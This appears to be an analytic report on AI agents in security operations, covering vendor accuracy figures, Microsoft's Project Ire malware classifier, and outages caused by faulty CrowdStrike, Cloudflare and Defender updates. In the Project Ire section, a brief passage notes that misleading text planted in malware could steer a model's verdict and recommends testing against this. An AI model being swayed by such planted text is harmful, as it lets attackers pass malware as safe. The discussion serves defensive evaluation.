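SentinelOne reports that a feature customers have used since June runs more than 8,500 critical investigations a day. More than a third of eligible customers use it, and it investigates nearly three times as many alerts as analysts do by hand. SentinelOne doesn't state how many investigations led to a response, how many responses ran without approval or how many verdicts were wrong. The new workflow functions were not yet generally available when the company announced them, so the months of production use tested investigation far more than response.

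The company also mentions a recent weekend when more than 5,000 critical alerts were investigated, "each in minutes". A rate of 8,500 a day would give about 17,000 in two days. Alerts could be rarer at weekends, or use of the feature may have grown since then, but the figures are not precise enough to estimate a workload. They do support the claim that investigations continue when few analysts are at work, which is an advantage if an attacker needs half an hour.

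The security company Blackpoint put a narrower system on general release in July 2026. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes an agent that contains high-confidence threats to user accounts in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace by itself. The narrow scope is sensible because a wrongly suspended account affects one employee and is easy to restore, unless it belongs to someone who restores accounts. But "high-confidence" means little without a precision figure, so buyers should ask for the agent's precision on live alerts and the number of cases used to calculate it.

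ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026) reports that Microsoft made Perception generally available in November 2026. Some of its agents simulate attacks on the customer, others detect them, and a third group fixes what the others find.

### A model's precision on live alerts

Microsoft has released detailed figures on its Dynamic Threat Detection Agent, which is built on a language model and reviews incidents in Defender, writing alerts about activity that existing alerts missed. Security Point Break (2026), a security blog, summarises 120 days of the agent's use with GPT-4.1 and notes that hardly any of Microsoft's competitors have published anything comparable.

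Of 1,088 graded alerts at 208 organisations, 80.1% were correct and the other 217 were false alarms. Under the invented costs in the threshold calculation, this precision would be high enough to justify isolating a laptop (threshold 0.2) but slightly too low for the server that takes orders (0.83). Precision was 72.9% for alerts about the first stage of an attack and 81.0% for alerts about activity after the break-in. The first group had only 118 alerts, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it is a problem for automatic response, because the early alerts are the ones that leave time to act.

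The agent is also slow for automatic response, with a median of 28 minutes per incident. The average criminal reaches a second machine in about the same time, so a playbook that waited for the agent's alerts would often act after the attacker had spread. Analysts can still use the alerts to find out what else the attacker did.

Customers graded 1,088 alerts, a small part of the agent's output. The agent wrote new alerts in about 15% of incidents, and the blog's cost figures cover 90,000 incidents, which suggests at least 13,500 alerts. The graded alerts would be about 8% of that number. If customers mostly graded alerts that had caught their attention, the true precision could be higher or lower than the measured figure. A newer model should do better, because GPT-5.4 raised the F1 score for recovering missed activity by 0.12, to 0.78, in a test on stored data.

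### Project Ire: from a verdict to a block

Project Ire is a Microsoft prototype in which a language model decides whether a program is malicious. Microsoft has described both how accurate its verdicts were and a case in which one led to a block, so the evidence on it covers more of this chain than the evidence on the systems above.

Ire analyzes a file without information about where it came from. Standard tools first identify the file's type and structure and map the order in which its parts can run. The model then examines the program function by function, using analysis tools that include decompilers, which turn machine code back into readable code. It adds each finding to a record called the chain of evidence. A validator compares the claims in the draft report with this record and with statements from human experts, and Ire then gives its verdict.

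In one example, Ire examined a program that shuts down antivirus software and wrongly described one function as a defence against analysis. The validator marked this claim unsupported. Ire still correctly judged the program malicious, because the code that stops the antivirus programs was easy to see. The validator can catch a claim that goes beyond the evidence, but Microsoft acknowledges that no automatic test can confirm the verdict itself and that malware classification depends on expert review.

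Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports two evaluations from 2025.

| | Windows drivers | Hard files |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A public list of drivers that attackers abuse, and harmless ones from Windows Update | Nearly 4,000 files that no other automated tool at Microsoft could classify |
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Harmless files flagged | 2% | 4% |

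The second test is much closer to real use, because its files were waiting for experts to examine them by hand and all dated from after the models' training cutoff. The published rates imply that a little over half of the files, roughly 2,200, were malicious. Ire caught about 580 of these and also flagged about 70 harmless files.

Help Net Security's *Project Ire* mistakenly reported this result as nearly nine in ten malicious files correctly flagged. That figure is the precision, the share of flagged files that were malicious. Only about a quarter of the malicious files were flagged (the recall).

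#### Why missing most malware can be acceptable

Ire's low recall does little harm if the files it doesn't flag stay in the queue for expert review. Experts were going to examine all of the nearly 4,000 files anyway. Ire would remove about 650 of them by judging them malicious, and experts would still examine the rest, so missed malware would do no more harm than it would have without Ire. If Ire wrongly blocked a file, however, it would cause harm that would not otherwise have occurred.

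This works only if nobody assumes that an unflagged file is safe. By the same estimate, about 49% of the files that Ire left unflagged were malicious, compared with 55% of all the files before Ire examined them. A verdict of harmless on a hard file was therefore almost useless, and about half the files that a company let run because of it would be malware.

At a precision of 0.89, blocking a file immediately is better than waiting only if a wrong block does less than about eight times as much harm as the malware would do during the wait. At 0.98, the limit is 49 times. A precision of 0.89 could be enough for an obscure file found on three computers. But Defender runs on more than a billion devices a month, and blocking a harmless program that millions of people use could do far more than eight times the harm that malware would do during a brief delay.

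The precision also depends on half the files in the queue being malicious. If only 1% were malicious, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 6%. Ire's figures are encouraging for the leftover files it was tested on, but they give no reason to run it on every new program on a company's computers.

#### The block and the results since

Microsoft calls a case against a file a "conviction" if it is strong enough to justify automatic blocking. Ire wrote one for a malware sample from an advanced persistent threat, a skilled group that stays in its targets' networks for a long time. According to Microsoft, no other reverse engineer at the company, human or machine, had written one for that sample before, and Defender has since blocked the sample. Microsoft doesn't state whether an expert reviewed the case before the block. The example is therefore good evidence that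 a model can build a case a security company will act on, but weaker evidence that the company lets the model act alone.

Later publications have reported individual cases rather than new rates. Microsoft's project page, *Project Ire*, as of August 2026, still gives the 2025 driver results and states that Ire "will ship" in Defender as Binary Analyzer.

A case from mid-2026 shows that Ire can detect malware that database lookups may miss. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes a variant of a known backdoor, a program that gives attackers hidden access. On 28 May, one of 72 security products on VirusTotal flagged the file, and a week later seven of 70 did. The file's hash was not on the published list of indicators, and the attackers had changed its file names and other surface details. Ire judged the file malicious in a single run, based on what the code did. A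 pipeline that required two database sources before blocking anything would have let the file through on the first day.

However, the researchers had searched for a file that behaved like the known backdoor, so they had good reason to expect Ire to call it malicious. One success on a file chosen this way can't justify revising the precision of 0.89, and the experiment included no harmless files that Ire could have wrongly flagged as malicious.

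The file also contained misleading text, perhaps by accident. One function's name suggested that it removed a driver, but the function made the malware start with Windows. Ire called the name suspicious but did not claim that the program intercepted network traffic. Another piece of text gave the author as Mustang Panda, a known espionage group, but Ire did not attribute the file to anyone. Microsoft's researchers point out that such text could steer a model's verdict. An attacker could also plant reassuring text in malware, and a fair test would include files that try this.

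### Choosing what the software may do

Kutscher advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as signs of a second, worse intrusion and to deal with them before an attacker starts working by hand. The possibility of a second intrusion raises D in the earlier formula, the damage done while the defender waits. Suppose that wrongly isolating a laptop costs 10,000 and an ordinary infection does 5,000 of damage during the wait. The company should then isolate first only if the alert is at least 67% likely to be real. If one infection in ten also brings ransomware that does 400,000 of damage in that time, D rises to 45,000 and the threshold falls to 18%.

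That is a large change, but it doesn't justify isolating a machine for every alert, because the alarms in the base-rate example were right only 11% of the time. The assumption of one in ten is also probably too high. Mandiant's 9% is a share of serious investigations, and the share among all malware alerts must be much smaller.

Kutscher also wants defenders to rely less on fixed indicators and more on detecting unusual behaviour, because attackers change their addresses and files quickly. The LOTUSLITE variant is evidence for this approach, but a company that adopts it has to set its automatic actions to allow for the extra false alarms that Paine warned of.

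Exclusions are the hardest setting to get right. Microsoft discourages them, and trackr.live recommends that managers outside the security team help decide which machines must never go offline automatically, such as a tablet in an operating theatre. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute warned in CSO Online that attackers can use untuned automation to disable administrators' accounts and so delay the response. Excluding every administrator would prevent this but leave the most valuable accounts unprotected. It seems better to exclude one emergency account that nobody uses day to day, store its password offline and raise an alarm whenever anyone signs in with it.

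The company's other automation needs checking too. Microsoft gives the example of a script that regularly makes sure all current employees have active accounts, and so would re-enable an account that Defender had just disabled to stop an attacker from using it.

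## Incident reports on faulty security updates that spread automatically

Security vendors automatically send new detection rules and settings to all their customers' machines, so a vendor's mistake can reach millions of computers before the customers notice it. CrowdStrike, the internet company Cloudflare and Microsoft all released faulty updates of this kind between July 2024 and May 2026, and CrowdStrike and Cloudflare published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

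Neither company blames a language model, nor do DigiCert and iTnews in their accounts of Microsoft's mistake. The incidents are therefore evidence of how errors spread and how recovery works, not of how often models err. They are still relevant because a faulty rule written by a model would go out through the same channels. They also can't show how often updates fail, because companies usually explain their failures at such length only when the damage is large.

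### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's endpoint agent, called a sensor, receives two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor contain program code and AI models. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends small files of rules, such as Channel File 291, that specify which behaviour the sensor should look for. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), detection engineers write these rules, which are separate from the sensor's AI models.

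The rules in this file described suspicious uses of named pipes, a Windows mechanism that lets programs exchange data. Each rule could set conditions on 21 pieces of information about an event, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm for almost five months, because every earlier rule had a wildcard in the 21st position, which accepts any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing entry. On 19 July, one of two new rules required a particular value there. The sensor tried to read a 21st entry from a list of 20, read memory that held no valid data, and crashed Windows.

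The dates and times below come from CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | CrowdStrike releases the sensor version that contains the mismatch |
| 5 March | The new type of rule passes a stress test, and the first such rule goes to customers |
| 8–24 April | Three more rules go out without trouble |
| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | CrowdStrike releases the faulty file |
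| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | CrowdStrike withdraws it |
| 22 July | CrowdStrike introduces automated repairs |
| 24 July | More than 97% of Windows sensors are online |
| 29 July | About 99% are online |

The intervention time was therefore at most 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft doesn't explain how it made this estimate. It can't have simply counted crash reports, because it collects only a sample, from customers who agree to share them.

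On average, the file disabled about 109,000 machines a minute. At that rate, it would have disabled more than a million in the first ten minutes, though the true rate surely varied. Machines that were off during the 78 minutes were not affected, and because it was just after midnight on the American east coast, servers there were probably more exposed than office laptops. The number of machines understates the harm. Microsoft attributes the broad economic and social effects to the use of CrowdStrike by companies that run critical services.

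#### Why the checks passed the file

CrowdStrike's validator checks each rule file against a list of definitions. The list wrongly included 21 pieces of information as available from the sensor, so the validator accepted a rule that used all 21. The check and the rule relied on the same wrong source, much like two threat feeds that copy the same blog post. Running the file in the sensor would have tested it without relying on that list. Since the crash came with the next named-pipe event, loading the file on one ordinary Windows computer would very probably have revealed the fault.

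The earlier tests had not covered the 21st position either. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard there, and the stress test used a rule that matched every possible value. Such a rule tests whether the sensor can handle a large number of matches, but it does not reveal errors that occur only when the sensor has to read a value.

CrowdStrike deployed the new rules partly because the four earlier ones had caused no problems. Four successes are weak evidence of safety, and none of those rules used the 21st position, so they provided no evidence about it. The interviewed manager who said people skipped reviews after a run of correct verdicts was worried about the same kind of reasoning.

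Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) independently confirms part of this account. Its analysis of crash reports found that CrowdStrike's driver, a program that runs inside the core of Windows, had read memory outside its permitted range. Microsoft did not investigate how the file caused this. The explanation about 20 and 21 fields comes from CrowdStrike, which supports it with a memory record from a crashed computer that contains 20 valid entries followed by an invalid one.

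#### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the machines

Ordinary programs can crash and restart while the computer keeps running. Microsoft points out that code in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can't do this, so when CrowdStrike's driver failed, it crashed Windows. The faulty file stayed on the disk, so each time the computer restarted, the driver loaded early, read the file and crashed Windows again.

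A corrected file was available from 05:27, but a computer had to stay online long enough to download it. CrowdStrike advised customers to restart affected computers so they could try again, preferably with a network cable, because a wired connection starts sooner than Wi-Fi. If the computer crashed again, somebody had to delete the faulty file by hand, which could also require a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. An administrator could repair a cloud server by detaching its disk, connecting it to a working server, deleting the file and putting the disk back.

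If half of the 8.5 million machines needed fifteen minutes of such work, the total would be about a million hours. On 23 July, CrowdStrike added the faulty file to its list of known bad files, which could automatically rescue some of the crashing machines if they had a strong network connection. Meanwhile, criminals were distributing malware disguised as a recovery manual and as a tool for fixing the crashes, so staff had to be careful where they got repair instructions.

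The recovery figures cover all Windows sensors, including those that never crashed, so they understate the share of affected machines that were still offline. If a third of the sensors had crashed, the 3% still offline on 24 July would have been 9% of the affected machines. By 29 July, the remaining gap was about 1%, similar to the normal week-to-week variation in the number of sensors online.

#### What CrowdStrike changed

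CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, so a similar mismatch in future should no longer crash the computer. The company also extended the validator, created tests that put a specific value in every field, and began testing each new rule before release.

CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages as well, starting with a small "canary" group and pausing to collect data before each wider release. Customers also have more control over when and where they receive the rules. Before the incident, customers could stay one or two versions behind on the sensor, but that choice did not cover the rule files, so a company that had avoided the newest sensor could still receive the faulty file within minutes of its release.

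### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network forwards visitors' requests to websites and blocks attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, an automated program. Website owners can block requests based on the score. The model needs a configuration file that lists its features, the traits of a request it uses to make a prediction.

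A database query generated this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare's systems sent it to every machine in the network. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in the database's permissions. The query was written on the assumption that it had access to only one set of tables. The change gave it access to a second set, so it listed features more than once.

The software that read the file allowed at most 200 features, well above the 60 or so in normal use, but the faulty file had more than 200. (Cloudflare describes the file as doubled in size, but 120 features would have been within the limit, so their number must have more than tripled.) The limit let the software reserve memory in advance. The software detected that the file exceeded the limit but had no safe way to handle it. It crashed instead of keeping the previous file, and visitors to customers' websites got error pages.

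| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare changes the database's permissions |
| 11:28 | The first errors appear in customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers reduce the harm by routing two services around the failing software |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the file is the cause and concentrate on restoring an old version |
| 14:24 | They stop the generation and distribution of new files |
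| 14:30 | A correct file reaches the network, and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

By this timeline, the intervention time was 2 hours and 56 minutes. The text of the same account gives the start as 11:20, eight minutes earlier. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its later plan for preventing such failures, reports an outage of about two hours and ten minutes. If the outage began at 11:28, it would have ended at about 13:38, when the engineers were still working to restore the old file.

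Detection took three minutes, and finding the cause took another two hours. A faster alarm would therefore have made little difference.

#### Why the failure looked like an attack

Cloudflare was gradually introducing the new permissions across a cluster of database machines. The query produced a faulty file when it ran on an updated part of the cluster and a good one elsewhere. Every five minutes the network received a new file, either good or faulty, so it failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal error. Once the whole cluster was updated, every file was faulty and the failure became constant.

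The engineers first suspected a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a target with traffic. There had been a series of very large ones in the preceding weeks. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence, and some of the team took this as a sign that an attacker was targeting both. Models made the same kind of mistake in the tests by Meng and colleagues. While looking for the cause, the engineers manipulated traffic and limited accounts, which could not fix a faulty file.

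Changing the database gradually did little to contain the harm and made the fault harder to diagnose. When a tenth of the cluster had the new permissions, about one file in ten would have been faulty, but each faulty file still went to the whole network. A staged release limits the damage only if the change doesn't affect anything outside the part of the system that has received it.

#### When a missing score counts as a bad one

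Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. A low score marks a request as probably automated, so websites that blocked bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors. Websites whose rules did not use the score were unaffected.

Of the failures described here, this one comes closest to a model's wrong verdict triggering an automatic response. The software had no valid score and supplied a number that customers' rules treated as a verdict, although the model had not misjudged the visitors. A company can make the same mistake with a language model. If a playbook isolates any machine whose "probably harmless" score is below 15, and a failed model returns zero, the playbook will isolate every machine it checks. The software needs a separate value for "no score", and the playbook needs an instruction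 for that case.

Many customers would have had trouble turning off their blocking rules because the login page of Cloudflare's dashboard relied on Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that also failed. Most users who were not already logged in could not log in. In Enriquez's test network, the automatic response similarly disabled an account that somebody might have needed to reverse that response.

After the outage, Cloudflare planned to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users. It also planned to add more switches for turning features off across the whole network, and to limit its error-reporting tools, which had slowed traffic further during the outage by using too much computing power.

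### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Less than three weeks later, another attempt to protect customers caused an outage. A critical flaw called React2Shell had become public that week in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Slowik used this flaw as an example of why defenders need to respond faster. To protect as many React users as possible, Cloudflare's engineers wanted its firewall to hold up to 1 megabyte of each request in memory for inspection, instead of 128 kilobytes.

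While releasing this change gradually, they noticed that an internal testing tool did not support the larger size. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off. They made this second change through a system that updates every server within seconds.

According to Cloudflare (2025), the second change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts followed at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and the errors ended a minute later. For 25 minutes, websites that used both the older software and Cloudflare's managed set of firewall rules returned errors. These websites accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

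The change had finished spreading two minutes before the first alert. If the engineers had reversed it as soon as they saw the alert, the outage would have been much shorter, but just as many websites would have failed.

#### A kill switch that caused an outage

The engineers turned off the testing tool with a kill switch, which quickly disables a malfunctioning rule. They followed the standard procedure, and the switch had helped in several earlier incidents, but nobody had ever applied it to a rule that ran another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped that rule, but later code failed when it looked for the rule's results and found none. The fault had been in the code for years. It did not occur in the newer version of the software, which is written in a programming language that prevents this kind of error.

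Several proposals for automatic response rely on people being able to stop or undo an action quickly. The December outage is a reason to test the stopping mechanism as thoroughly as the action itself, and on every type of rule it might have to disable, so that it isn't used on a type for the first time during an emergency.

Cloudflare believed the changes it had planned after the November outage would have helped, but it had not finished them. It stopped all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them. In spring 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had completed the work that would have prevented both outages. This claim is plausible because the causes of both are known, but it is less reassuring about other kinds of faults.

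#### Letting traffic through when a check fails

Under one planned change, if a file was corrupt or oversized, the software would log the error and then either return to a known good state or pass traffic without a score, instead of refusing requests. This approach, which engineers call failing open, keeps websites running but lets bots and perhaps attacks through until somebody fixes the file.

Whether a service should admit everyone or refuse everyone when a security check fails depends on the service. For a news site, admitting bots for three hours is probably better than turning away all its readers. A login system should usually refuse everyone, since a stranger who gets in can do lasting damage. In November, Cloudflare's login service refused most people who tried to sign in, but nobody whose authentication failed reached the applications behind it. Cloudflare expects to let customers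 choose between the two options for some services.

### Microsoft Defender, April and May 2026

In spring 2026, Microsoft Defender mistakenly classified two root certificates from the certificate issuer DigiCert as a Trojan called Cerdigent, rated the threat "severe" and quarantined the certificates. Windows uses root certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust. If one is missing, software may reject legitimate sites and programs that depend on it. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) reports that the error alarmed users who thought malware had infected their systems.

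Notebookcheck writes that the detection matched the certificates' hashes, and that both certificates are on virtually every Windows computer. Hashes rarely cause false alarms, but if the hash of something harmless gets onto the detection list, every match with it is a false positive.

#### When it started

Sources differ on when the faulty detection first went out. Notebookcheck and Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, date it to 30 April. Airlock Digital's *When Certificate Trust Fails* dates the faulty updates to 3 May and identifies them as versions 1.449.424 and 1.449.425. iTnews mentions only version 1.449.425.

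In *Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha*, posted on Microsoft's support forum at 11:33 UTC on 3 May, Sandlund (2026) asked whether the alert was a false positive. At 15:14, a volunteer moderator replied that version 1.449.430.0 had solved the problem. The intervention time was therefore about three days if the detection went out on 30 April, but may have been only a few hours if it went out on 3 May.

Another user in the forum thread saw the alert in Defender but not in two other companies' security products. Comparing products is a quick and fairly good way to recognise a false alarm, provided that they don't share a source. The comparison didn't protect the certificates, because Defender had already quarantined them.

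#### Microsoft's explanation

Writing for DigiCert, Hanspal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware* that Microsoft confirmed an error in its detection logic and that nobody had compromised the certificates. This explanation leaves open whether a person or a program created the detection and which checks it passed. A trial scan of one normal Windows computer should have revealed the error, so Microsoft either didn't run one or ran one that didn't include root certificates.

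iTnews reports a theory from security researchers. An attacker had infected a DigiCert employee's computer with malware disguised as a customer's screenshot, and stole codes that were then used to obtain 60 certificates for signing software. Criminals used some of these to make malware look legitimate. Microsoft may have been trying to block the stolen certificates and caught DigiCert's own root certificates by mistake. That would resemble blocking the real delivery firm's website because criminals had imitated the firm. The theory is unproven, however. The two root certificates played no part in the theft, and Hanspal describes the two events as separate.

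#### Why this recovery was easier

A new version of Defender, delivered through the same channel as the error, removed the faulty detection and restored the certificates. This was possible because the computers kept running and Defender had quarantined the certificates instead of destroying them. Hanspal writes that the certificates "should be automatically restored", so a company that depends on them has reason to check. Neither Hanspal nor iTnews mentions any later change to how Microsoft tests or releases detections.

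#### A correct block that stopped backups

iTnews also describes a Microsoft update that caused trouble even though the intelligence behind it was right. From 14 April, Windows updates blocked vulnerable versions of psmounterex.sys, a driver that several backup programs use to open stored copies of a disk. The driver has a flaw with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, so there was a good reason to block it. But customers of Acronis, NinjaOne and other suppliers then had problems opening their backups or restoring files from them.

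Companies need to restore files after a ransomware attack, so blocking this driver at the wrong time could be very expensive. An advisory had described the flaw in 2023, and Microsoft didn't explain why it had taken until April 2026 to block the driver. Waiting a few more weeks would have done much less harm, and Microsoft could have used that time to ask the backup companies to replace the driver.

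### Staged release and the channels that bypass it

Both CrowdStrike and Cloudflare already used staged release before their outages. In each case, the faulty item went through a faster channel.

| Incident | What the company released gradually | What it sent to everyone at once |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | New versions of the sensor | The file of rules |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | The change to database permissions | The feature file for the bot model |
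| Cloudflare, December 2025 | The firewall's larger memory limit | The command to turn off the testing tool |

Faulty security updates spread automatically partly because companies treat program code as risky and data as safe. CrowdStrike emphasises that its rule files are "configuration data", not code. But a program can crash on unexpected data as easily as on a mistake in its own code. After the December outage, Cloudflare planned to give data for rapid threat response the same gradual release and health checks as its software.

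Threat intelligence written by a model is also data. A pipeline that turns reports into rules will probably use the fastest channel available, because it is built for speed. It may also publish rules more often. Suppose one rule in 10,000 has a fault that disables machines. A vendor that publishes five rules a day will release such a fault about once every five and a half years. If a model raises output to 50 rules a day and the fault rate stays the same, that becomes about once every 200 days. If Project Ire wrongly judges a file to be malicious, that verdict could presumably reach customers the same way the certificate detection did, since Defender enforces both.

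#### Which faults a first stage would catch

Releasing the CrowdStrike file to a few hundred machines first would have revealed the fault within minutes, because it crashed every susceptible machine at the next named-pipe event. The faulty certificate detection should have been almost as easy to catch, since a new rule that finds the same Trojan on nearly every computer in the first stage is almost certainly wrong. CrowdStrike includes sudden increases in false positives among the problems that its staged release should now detect.

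Cloudflare's feature file is a harder case because the fault was intermittent. If the first group had failed on one file and recovered with the next, an automatic release system might have marked the problem as resolved. To avoid this, it would have to stop all releases after the first failure until an engineer had explained the cause.

The blocked backup driver might have gone unnoticed in a first stage, because most people don't restore a backup in a normal week. To find that kind of fault, the vendor has to deliberately test tasks that are important but rare.

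#### What the delay costs

Cloudflare had good reason to send out its feature file quickly, because attackers change their tactics quickly. But staging need not take long. Suppose Cloudflare sent each new file to 1% of its machines, waited five minutes, then sent it to 10% and waited another five. The remaining 90% would always run a file ten minutes older than necessary. Bot scores would probably be slightly less accurate all year round, but the risk of a three-hour outage would be much lower.

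The delay matters more when a vendor is defending against an attack in progress. When attackers begin to exploit a flaw within hours, an hour of staging may be acceptable but a week is not. Vendors could set the wait separately for each release, as long as even the most urgent releases go to some machines first. In December, a minute's pause after the first 1% of servers might have been enough to reveal the fault, because the affected websites failed as soon as the change arrived.

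#### Making sure that a reversal works

Cloudflare could reverse its changes quickly because it controlled every affected machine. In November, its engineers put an old file into the distribution queue and restarted the software. Even then, services took more than two and a half hours to recover fully. After the repair, so many people tried to log in at once that the dashboard became unreliable again until about 15:30.

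CrowdStrike's software ran on its customers' machines, many of which could no longer receive the correction after the faulty update. A vendor should therefore test whether a machine that has received a bad update can still download and install the next one. CrowdStrike's plans after the outage included tests of reversing an update. Microsoft's quarantine is a good model for less drastic actions because it keeps a copy of whatever it removes.

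Customers can prepare too. The logistics company could let its laptops receive new rules immediately and its servers an hour later, if the vendor allows this. It should also keep the recovery keys for its encrypted disks somewhere that doesn't depend on the same security product. If the only copy is on a server that the faulty update has crashed, staff have to repair that server before the other machines, and they may need one of those keys to unlock its disk.
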